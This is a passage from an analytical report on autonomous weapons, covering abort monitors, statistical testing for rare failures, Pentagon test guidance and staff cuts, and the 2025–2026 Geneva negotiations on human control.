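The same monitor also becomes harder to justify as the weapon gets better:

| Faulty engagements in 100,000 | Wrongful attacks stopped | Proper attacks stopped | Proper attacks stopped per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 2 |
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 21 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 2,000 | 210 |

These figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent of the weapon's. If half of the 100 faults came from something that causes both to err, the monitor could catch only 95% of the other 50, or about 48. It would still stop 1,998 proper attacks.

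If there is time, the monitor could pause an attack and call an operator instead of aborting it. The operator would then check 2,093 cases instead of 100,000, which at two minutes each would take about 70 hours instead of more than 3,300. But more than 95% of the alarms would be false, so operators might learn to dismiss them.

### Why a commander might switch it off

A unit that uses this weapon 50 times has about a 64% chance of at least one false abort, and only about a 5% chance that the monitor catches a real fault. Most commanders would therefore know the monitor only for aborting attacks when nothing was wrong.

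A commander might not recognise a correct abort. A pilot saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can see how close the ground was, but a commander whose drone turns away from a bus sees a failed attack, unless someone later finds out what was in the bus. Commanders also have less reason than pilots to tolerate a safety system's mistakes. Auto GCAS protects the pilot, who can switch it off, while a weapon's monitor mainly protects civilians and friendly troops, who have no say in whether it stays on.

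A less sensitive monitor could therefore save more people. Suppose a second design catches only 80% of faults but aborts just 0.1% of proper attacks. It stops 80 wrongful attacks and about 100 proper ones. If every unit leaves it on, 20 wrongful attacks get through. The first design lets only 5 through if it is always on, but it lets through more than the second if units switch it off for more than about 16% of engagements. The designers of Auto GCAS followed similar reasoning when they ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions".

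But a weapon's designers shouldn't copy that order without asking who bears the risk. A pilot who accepts less protection is mostly endangering himself, while a commander who does so endangers other people, so the users' tolerance for risk is a poor guide to how many missed faults are acceptable. An army could instead require a senior officer's approval to disable the monitor and keep a record of each time this happens. The record should also cover aborts, as it does for Auto GCAS, because investigators can't work out the monitor's error rates from a list of cancelled attacks alone.

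### Limits that are easier to monitor

A monitor works much better with limits that don't depend on what the target is. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* says that requirements for such a system have to be clear, complete and free of contradictions. A limit like "stop after 20 minutes" meets that standard, unlike "do not attack civilians."

| Limit | What the monitor measures | What it can miss |
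|---|---|---|
| Time | Time since activation | Any mistake made before the time runs out |
| Ammunition | Shots fired or munitions released | Where they went |
| Place | The weapon's position and aiming point | A protected person or object inside the permitted area |
| No-strike list | The aiming point and the listed locations | Anything that nobody has listed |

Limits on time and ammunition are the easiest to enforce, because a clock and a counter can be entirely separate from the targeting software, like the physical interlocks on a gun. A monitor can apply these limits with almost no false aborts, so commanders have little reason to complain if planners have set them sensibly.

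Place is harder, because the monitor must know its position and leave room to turn. The fallback on the X-62A was a level turn through 180 degrees. An aircraft flying at speed *V* and banked at an angle *φ* turns in a circle of radius

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres a second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft heading straight for the boundary must start its turn at least that far away, and earlier if its position might be wrong by a kilometre. The monitor also needs its own navigation unit, or one error could mislead both it and the main system.

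A no-strike list can be out of date, but commanders can read it before the mission, unlike a classifier's judgment. They can ask a local hospital or an aid agency whether it is complete, and correct it without retraining the weapon.

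## Testing for rare failures before a weapon is fielded

A buyer has to know how often the weapon goes wrong to decide whether a monitor's false aborts are worth accepting. If one attack in 1,000 is wrongful, a few dozen test firings will probably not include one.

### Three clean trials for every planned attack

Suppose a weapon makes a wrongful attack with probability *p* each time, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean series does not show that *p* is zero, but it makes high values of *p* implausible. Testers usually work at 95% confidence, which means they reject any *p* that would have given a clean series less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't reject solves

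(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If one trial fails, testers need a longer series to support the same claim.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
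| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

An army that plans 5,000 attacks and would accept one wrongful attack among them needs a wrongful-attack rate of no more than 1 in 5,000. Supporting that rate requires 15,000 trials without a wrongful attack, or three for every attack planned.

A weapon that meets the safety limit can still fail such a test. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 attacks, a weapon that fails only once in 10,000 still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. After a single failure, the testers could continue to about 4,740 trials and pass the weapon if it doesn't fail again. They should settle this rule beforehand, because it also raises the chance that a weapon that fails once in 1,000 attacks will pass, from 5% to nearly 8%.

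Even a test record with no failures may support only a modest claim about reliability. The 14 successful tests of safety limits on the X-62A rule out only failure rates above about 19%. The 1,670 failure-free automatic recoveries in the Auto GCAS trials rule out failure rates above about 1 in 560.

The 3/*n* limit applies when trials are the only evidence. Engineers can open a bridge without first driving 300,000 lorries over it because they understand steel well enough to calculate what the bridge will bear, and a few tests can confirm the calculation. But machine-learning components may have no underlying physical model that predicts their outputs consistently, according to the Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). For those components, testers depend much more on trials of the whole system.

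### Why trials prove less than they appear to

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the attacks to come, but in war the enemy influences the conditions of those attacks. Suppose a weapon fails once in 100,000 attacks in clear air and once in 10 in thick smoke, and that one trial in 1,000 involves smoke. The weapon then has about a 72% chance of passing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the enemy finds that smoke hides its vehicles and uses it in half of all engagements, the weapon will fail in one attack out of 20, which is about 450 times the failure rate expected in the trials.

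The side using a weapon can also change the conditions in which it operates. The Pentagon's guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon has no operator to adjust to the new task during the attack, so somebody has to test whether the weapon can do it.

Trials also provide less evidence when they resemble one another. The 1,670 recoveries by Auto GCAS took place on 103 flights. If the recoveries on each flight were so alike that they amounted to a single trial, the record supports a failure rate of only about 1 in 35. The right figure is between 1 in 35 and 1 in 560, depending on how much the conditions varied within a flight. Image tests have the same problem in a more extreme form. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent pictures.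 A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces that many pictures in less than three hours, but most would show the same vehicles in the same light.

Deliberately varying the test conditions helps, but nobody can try every combination. The Pentagon's guidebook lists factors such as sun angle, snow, bystanders and enemy actions, and estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations. Just 20 factors with three settings each give about 3.5 billion, which would take 110 years to test at one a second. An approach called combinatorial testing can cover every possible pair of settings in a few dozen well-chosen tests, which makes it good at finding faults that two conditions cause together. But such tests could easily have missed the combination involved in the 2003 Tornado accident, which included at least three conditions: a silent IFF system, a flight path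 like a missile's and a battery with almost no outside information.

A software update can invalidate some or all of the earlier trials. At 100 trials a day, 2,995 trials take a month, so a weapon whose software changes every two weeks would never complete them if each update restarted the count. Earlier trials probably still count after an update to the map display, but it is much harder to know which results still hold after developers retrain a classifier, since training on the same data twice can produce different models. The directive requires new tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must also examine how the weapon behaves in any new operating state, and a change in how it moves between states may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

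Few systems keep learning in the field yet, but a weapon that did would update itself, perhaps many times a day, and test results would apply only to the version tested. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, which could be sensible in a forest but a serious fault on brown soil. Such a system can also forget what it learned about rare situations because it practises only on common ones. If every weapon in a fleet learned separately, a clean record for one would be weak evidence about the others, although the fleet would be less likely to make the same mistake all at once. Developers can avoid most of these problems by collecting data in the field, retraining at a base and testing the new version before releasing it.

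### What simulation can and can't prove

A computer can run a million simulated engagements overnight. If none fails, the bound inside the simulation is 3 in a million. But a weapon with a clean simulated record can still fail in any engagement that the simulation gets wrong, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulation is wrong.

To estimate the last term, testers must compare the simulation with live trials. If 100 live trials all match the simulation, testers can conclude only that it is wrong less than about 3% of the time. The bound on the real failure rate is then also about 3%, and the million simulated runs have contributed almost nothing to it. Testers can learn more from each live trial by comparing measurements, such as how far the weapon's aim was from the target, as well as whether it passed. Even so, they cannot use the simulation to find out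 how the weapon responds to an aircraft with a dead IFF system if the simulation's designers never thought of that case.

Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. Software can search for conditions in which a small change in input sharply changes the weapon's behaviour, and testers can then recreate those conditions on a range. Simulation is also the only safe way to test the weapon repeatedly in some dangerous situations.

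### Evidence from other methods

Because trials are so limited, engineers also examine the design. The directive requires them to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for system safety. They list the ways a system could do harm, rate each for severity and probability, and reduce the risk. An official must then accept the remaining risk, and a larger risk requires a more senior official. The standard ranks removing a hazard from the design above adding a safety device, and ranks both above warnings and training.

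For software, the standard has engineers grade each function by the severity of the harm it could cause and by how much control the software has over it, rather than by a failure probability. Higher grades require more analysis and testing. The top level of control covers software that can cause an accident before anyone or anything else can intervene. Following the standard can show that engineers looked for a hazard and dealt with it, but it does not show how often the software fails, and it cannot cover a hazard that nobody listed.

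Analysts can use a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, to look for harm that can occur even when every part works. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, then ask when each command would be dangerous. A command can be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or too long or short. On a Patriot battery, they could have found that an order to bring the launchers to ready is unsafe when the battery is in automatic mode. After an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had gone through the mandatory safety processes, a team applied the method to it. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The results depend heavily on the experts who do the analysis and don't include probabilities.

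Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, such as cutting the radio link or feeding the weapon a false position. It can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a drone loses its link once in 100 flights, and its makers want to show that a lost link leads to a wrongful attack less than once in 10,000 flights. They would need about 30,000 ordinary flights. If they instead cut the link themselves in 300 flights and the drone responds safely every time, they can conclude that it responds wrongly to less than 1% of lost links. Since it loses its link in 1% of flights, that means less than one wrongful attack in 10,000 flights. The result holds only for this fault, and only if cutting the link on a range resembles losing it in battle.

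In adversarial testing, a separate team plays the enemy and tries to make the weapon fail. One success proves that the weapon has a weakness, but a lack of success proves less because the real enemy may be cleverer or have more time and, according to the guidebook, assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. The amount of work the team needed to cause a failure is therefore more informative than the share of its attempts that succeeded. A weapon that the team defeated in an afternoon has a serious weakness even if 999 of the team's 1,000 attempts failed.

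Formal proof can cover every case the specification describes, which no number of trials can do. It suits small parts such as a timer, an interlock or the logic that decides between "fire" and "hold fire". It becomes very expensive for large systems, and it may not suit parts that interact with the physical world in complicated ways.

An assurance case puts all this evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this weapon will rarely attack civilian vehicles in this desert", breaks it into smaller claims about the sensors, the classifier, the area and the crew, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. A reviewer can then see which claims depend on a single simulation, although this does not make weak evidence any stronger. If refugees later cross the desert, the users can also see which parts of the argument no longer hold.

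Some failures will appear only after fielding. The Pentagon concedes in its guidebook that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many failures with severe consequences are very rare. It recommends monitoring fielded systems and continuing to try to make them fail. If a weapon records its internal state, investigators can distinguish a coding error from a faulty sensor or a gap in the training data. They can also count near misses, such as a bus that the classifier almost labelled as a military truck. Near misses should be more common than wrongful attacks, so a problem may show up before it kills anyone. The drones in Ukraine that operate without a radio link cannot send such records back, so their makers would miss most of this evidence.

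### Testing the override

A weapon's failure rate can be multiplied by its operators' failure rate to get the rate of unstopped failures only if the two kinds of failure are independent. If they are, a weapon that fails once in 1,000 attacks, with operators who stop 90% of the failures, has one unstopped failure in 10,000 attacks. But if half of the weapon's failures happen under jamming that also blocks the command to stop, operators who stop 90% of the other half stop only 45% of all failures. The rate of unstopped failures is then 5.5 in 10,000 attacks, or about 1 in 1,800.

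The key measure is the share of real failures that operators miss. A drill on a clear day with a working link does not measure this. A proper test would include failures that occur while the link is jammed, the display is frozen, or a second sensor gives the same wrong reading.

An override takes far fewer trials to test than the weapon does, because testers can stage the failures. If operators stop all of 29 staged failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that operators stop at least 90% of such failures. If operators miss one, testers need 46 staged failures to support the same claim. Together with 2,995 clean trials of the weapon, the 29 successful stops would support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for failures that operators don't stop. Showing this without separate override tests would take about 30,000 trials. Confidence in the combined rate is at least 90%, rather than 95%, because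 either of the two bounds could be wrong. The smaller number of trials is also not enough if the staged failures are easier to notice than real ones.

A crew that gets a staged failure every hour learns to look for the next one, so its score will be too high. Patriot crews, by contrast, had to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happened. At one failure every 100 hours of watch, staging 29 failures takes 2,900 hours. A test office can divide those hours among several crews, which also makes the trials less alike.

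Testers should record the whole intervention time in each trial, because an average can hide slow responses. If 90 operators out of 100 stop a drone in 2 seconds and the other 10 take 30 seconds, the average is 4.8 seconds. That looks safe for a drone that strikes 8 seconds after choosing the wrong target, but one operator in ten would be too late. The test must also include attacks that should go ahead, since otherwise an operator who always presses stop would get a perfect score.

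The stop command needs to be tested in different sequences and combinations with other commands. In Arkin's design, an operator's command to stop could cancel a later command from the governor to hold fire. Testing the two commands together would have revealed this fault, but testing each separately would not.

### The Pentagon's guidance

The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which helps engineers improve a design, from operational testing, which shows whether the finished weapon works under realistic conditions. The armed services have their own test teams, while the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) sets policy and oversees major programmes.

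In December 2024 the test office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems followed in 2025, as did the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook on autonomous systems offers advice and "is not a directive".

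The manual sensibly requires developers and testers to share one set of test data, and testers to keep another set that the developers never see. This independent set must contain no examples from the other sets, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Without it, developers could adjust a model until it passed a known test. Even a secret set becomes less useful with repeated testing, because developers learn something each time they hear how their model scored. Enlarging the set over time would help, and the manual suggests this but does not require it.

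It also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for. They must check whether users can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" in time to prevent unintended results, which in effect requires them to test the override. Testers also have to support ways to disengage a fielded system or return it to an earlier version of its software. But the manual sets no pass mark for any of these requirements, such as how many failures operators must stop or how quickly, and no minimum number of trials.

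The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or generative AI. The test office plans to add both when test procedures mature. The manual therefore excludes networks like the one that flew the simulated X-62A, as well as large language models. The directive's general duty to test still applies to weapons that use them, but the manual gives testers no procedures to follow.

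The manual also doesn't specify how much evidence amounts to "sufficient confidence", the directive's standard. A complete answer would give a failure rate, a confidence level, the number of independent trials and the conditions they covered. Colijn and Podar argue that testing cannot ensure predictability at all, because nobody can measure a behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Their argument shows why testing can't be exhaustive, but testing is still useful. A series of 2,995 trials without a failure rules out many unreliable weapons, and a commander who knows which conditions the trials covered can choose to stay within them.

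### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In his memo, he claimed that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He also ordered all contractor support to end within seven days. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

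Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they start from different totals. The office had 94 people in post before the order, so a limit of 46 is a cut of about half. Authorised civilian posts fell by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of the reorganisation in June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) credits it with streamlining some processes. But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

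The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to GAO figures in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes per staff member still rose, from about 2.8 before the staff cut to 3.8 after it. These ratios exclude contractors, whose departure must have added to the load. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, which campaigns for government oversight, gives a planned fall from 251 programmes to 152, perhaps because it counted at a different date.

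Weapons on the Pentagon's fast track have even less independent oversight. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, which are outside its formal mandate. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should bring those programmes into the mandate. Congress had ordered the office to report on how the reorganisation affected its testing, and that report was overdue by May 2026.

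GAO's finding concerns the office's capacity to notice problems, and none of this evidence proves that the cut has let a dangerous weapon through. A smaller office could report fewer defects simply because it looks for fewer, so a fall in reported defects would be poor evidence that the cut did no harm.

On 30 July 2026 the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military identity card to see them. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that hiding malfunctions could cost service members their lives. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires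 the office to publish its annual reports online.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for a report that describes exactly when a sensor fails. It is weaker for the number of trials and the number of failures, which would be of little help to someone trying to cause a failure. Outsiders need both numbers to work out what failure rate a test supports, and the Pentagon could publish them without describing how or when the failures happened.

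### Fielding early and learning from users

A good argument for faster fielding is that soldiers use weapons in ways testers do not expect, and find faults that tests on a range would not reveal. A weapon also protects nobody while it is being tested, and if testing takes years, the enemy may have changed tactics by the time the weapon arrives.

Using a weapon in combat also produces evidence quickly. At the reported rate of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches a month, it takes about six weeks to accumulate 2,995 uses against a real enemy and in real weather. In December 2025, GAO recommended testing in repeated short cycles with continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

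However, GAO also wanted testers involved when officials first plan how to buy a weapon. Its approach would move independent testing earlier and spread it over the weapon's life, which is hard to do with fewer testers. The approach is therefore a much better argument for speed than for a smaller test office.

Users' feedback also misses the failures that matter most. Soldiers will report a drone that crashes or a gun that jams. But if a drone destroys a farm truck and its software records a military truck, they may report a success. Even when an error is visible, few soldiers will see it. A unit that makes 50 attacks with a weapon that fails once in 1,000 will probably see no failure, and its soldiers will say that the weapon works. Finding these failures requires combining the records of many units and checking what the weapon actually hit.

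The directive requires the test office to set standards for collecting data after weapons are fielded. The policy of fielding weapons earlier makes this work more important, but the Pentagon has cut the office by half.

Finding a weapon's faults through use also harms the people near its targets. If a new weapon goes wrong once in 50 attacks, its first 2,995 uses will include about 60 wrongful attacks. Users may discover the fault after the first few, but only if someone is checking the attacks for errors.

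Early fielding is therefore easier to defend for some weapons than for others. When an interceptor is used against drones over empty ground, most of its errors result in a missed drone or a wasted interceptor. Its crew can see both, so an army can field it early and learn from each launch. A weapon that searches for vehicles on roads can kill a family the first time it goes wrong, and its users may never find out. The army should complete the trials before fielding that weapon, start in areas with few civilians, and expand its use only as fast as the results can be checked.

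## The Geneva negotiations on limits and human control

Governments can restrict where, when and against what an army uses an autonomous weapon, even if tests cannot rule out rare failures and nobody can count on an override. Diplomats have discussed such restrictions in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a protocol that everyone else supports.

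### Controls before and during an attack

Governments at the talks readily agree that people must control weapons, but they disagree about what control involves. In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, broke the idea down into practical measures. Their report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, sorts the measures into three groups:

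- limits on the weapon, such as which targets it may attack, for how long and over what area, and whether it has a mechanism that switches it off;
- limits on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them away with barriers and warnings;
- human supervision, in which people watch the weapon and can intervene.

Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining these measures, which makes sense because they fail for different reasons. Jamming can end supervision but does not stop a timer, and a barrier keeps civilians out even if the weapon's software cannot recognise them. But only a person watching can respond to something the planners did not foresee, such as villagers walking round the barrier to reach their fields.

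The report leaves the right combination to the circumstances. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, wanted firmer rules. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they use a scale of human involvement that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had devised:

1. A person studies the situation and picks the target.
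2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software picks the target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Armies would have to use one of the top two levels of human control unless states had agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon, mission and environment. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles might qualify for level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person involved partly as a fail-safe, to keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. They also want someone to be accountable, and a moral agent to make the decision to kill.

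Their scheme gives negotiators a default, which the list of measures lacks. However, level 4 covers both a slow drone and an automatic gun that fires too fast for a veto to achieve much. Jamming can also move a weapon from level 4 to level 5 during an attack. States could therefore classify each weapon by the control that remains when its link fails. Weapons that fall to level 5 under this test would need strict limits on their targets and surroundings.

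### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restricts all others. It set out its latest arguments in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The case against unpredictable weapons rests on the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit, or limit its effects, cannot direct it at a military target. But the effects must be acceptable as well as foreseeable. In the earlier hypothetical, where a classifier mislabels 1% of 2,000 civilian vehicles, the commander can predict about 20 wrongful attacks quite accurately. The ICRC therefore wants to keep a draft rule against using weapons whose effects users cannot both anticipate and limit.

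The proposed ban on targeting people would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in existing treaties. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation where such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

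Infantry are lawful targets, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would deprive a country short of soldiers of a weapon that spares its own troops. Arkin would also answer that a robot can wait when it is unsure. But recognising surrender is one of the hardest perception tasks in war, and nobody has published tests showing that a weapon can do it reliably. Until someone publishes such tests, the ICRC has the better argument. A ban would also avoid a dispute over acceptable error rates, since reviewers would only have to check whether a weapon is built or set to attack people.

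The ban would not protect everyone an autonomous weapon might kill. It would apply to the quadcopters near Bakhmut if they were searching for soldiers, but not to Patriot, which targets missiles and aircraft, including aircraft with people aboard.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The law of war also permits attacks on civilian objects that an enemy is using for military purposes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon launched while the bus was carrying soldiers could destroy it once it was carrying civilians again, even if the weapon identified the bus perfectly. A tank is much less likely to switch to civilian use while a weapon is in the air.

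This rule would have prohibited an autonomous attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because propane tanks are not military by nature. It would not prevent software from mistaking a farm truck for a military one, or protect people standing next to a military tank.

### Arguments for relying on existing law

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and argue that existing laws suffice, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. An army that uses an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, or fails to take feasible precautions, already breaks the law of war.

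At a meeting in September, American delegates asked instead for more work on how existing rules apply and which measures help states follow them, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They also proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information about their practices, since both technology and practice change quickly. In 2023 the United States had launched a non-binding political declaration on military AI, which calls for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. So the United States accepts the idea of an override but doesn't want a treaty to require one.

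Guidance is easier to update than a treaty, and states that would never sign binding rules may accept it. But the law of war sets no maximum time, area or number of attacks for an autonomous weapon. Under the same duty to take precautions, one army could set a time limit of ten minutes and another ten hours. Austria warned the meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said autonomous weapons had large advantages and could reduce harm. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of control. Under that approach, a government could treat programming a drone's coordinates before launch as sufficient control, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

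Türkiye does not want the talks to lead to a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's last day. India is less categorical. It wants further discussion and worries that rules could stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research.

### What the expert group adopted

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on elements for a possible agreement under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. The group had agreed in 2023 that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more detailed. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

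Under the December draft, states should limit a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also train operators, provide understandable interfaces, reduce automation bias and test weapons, including by realistic simulation.

A limit on engagements directly caps the damage that can occur without an override. If a weapon needs fresh human approval after *N* attacks and may operate for a time *L*, wrongful attacks cannot exceed

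min(*M*, *r* × *L*, *N*),

where *M* is the ammunition and *r* the rate of wrongful attacks. In the earlier example of a hundred drones with a shared fault, a limit of 20 minutes still allowed 200 wrongful attacks. If each drone could attack only once before someone approved more, the maximum would be 100. If the limit were ten for the whole operation, it would be ten, but the drones would have to share a running count, which jamming could prevent. Commanders could avoid this problem by launching only ten drones at a time. The wording of the draft leaves open whether the limit applies to each weapon or to the whole operation.

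Under the draft clause closest to an override, states should ensure that people can switch weapons off "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "and/or" makes human intervention optional, so a munition that nobody can recall would satisfy the clause if it destroyed itself after an hour. The draft also does not define "timely".

The wording on predictability changed several times. An earlier draft called for effects that were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for a weapon's use. The group had deleted this by December. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return, arguing that human control means little without those qualities. By July the draft included a similar requirement and another for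 testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", and the ICRC urged states to keep both.

On 3 September, in den Bosch presented a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting, records him saying that he had added explanations because some delegations did not regard these words as agreed legal terms. He had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened their existing duties.

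The group reached agreement the following night. In den Bosch had proposed that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, so the agreement is officially dated 4 September, though the talks ended early on the 5th. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version drops all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design, development and ethics. It also covers only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. This excludes human rights law, which governs police use of weapons, a concern of the ICRC.

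In den Bosch said the adopted elements still require control and human judgment, and include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. One requirement is that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement preserves part of the idea of predictability, because nobody can understand the expected effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. But it sets no standard for how often the weapon may depart from expectations. France listed several missing elements, including the technical details of testing, reviews of modified weapons, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

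The adopted text is non-binding, so it creates no legal duty to provide an override. It is less clear whether the text still recommends one. Neither in den Bosch's summary nor the published criticism mentions the deactivation clause, though Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. Türkiye stated for the record that, in its understanding, the elements do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

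The definition may prove more useful to advocates of regulation. In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A gun with an automatic mode would therefore probably count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew approves each shot. A weapon that picks its own targets from a general class would also count, but attacking a specific group of targets that people had chosen, such as one particular formation, would not be enough to make a weapon autonomous. The Zaporizhzhia strike would therefore be as hard to classify under this definition as under the American ones.

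### The Review Conference

The treaty's members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it began, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that talks without one would continue to stall while armies deployed the weapons. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

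Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected even to "negotiate".

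The conference ended early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. Anews reports that the experts are due to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from formally reviewing how states had carried out the existing treaty.

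Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to another Anews report. The mandate is an advance because states have now committed to producing an instrument. But the states that blocked negotiations this year can also block a binding protocol in 2028, and even a non-binding text needs their consent.

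Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can veto a decision. In October, 163 states in one of its committees voted for a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly could start such talks, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the work to another forum because that could deepen divisions. A treaty without the main military powers might still discourage other countries from buying the weapons it banned, but it would do little for people near a front line if none of the countries fighting there had joined.

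### Checking an override from outside

A duty to provide an override would be hard to verify even if every state accepted it. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a supervised and an unsupervised drone may look identical and differ only in their software. Some weapons, such as Patriot and Phalanx, have both modes. An inspector who watches an operator stop such a weapon can't know which mode the crew will select later, or whether an update will disable the stop command.

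A government could also satisfy a simple rule by showing inspectors a working stop button, even if its crews had never practised using it.

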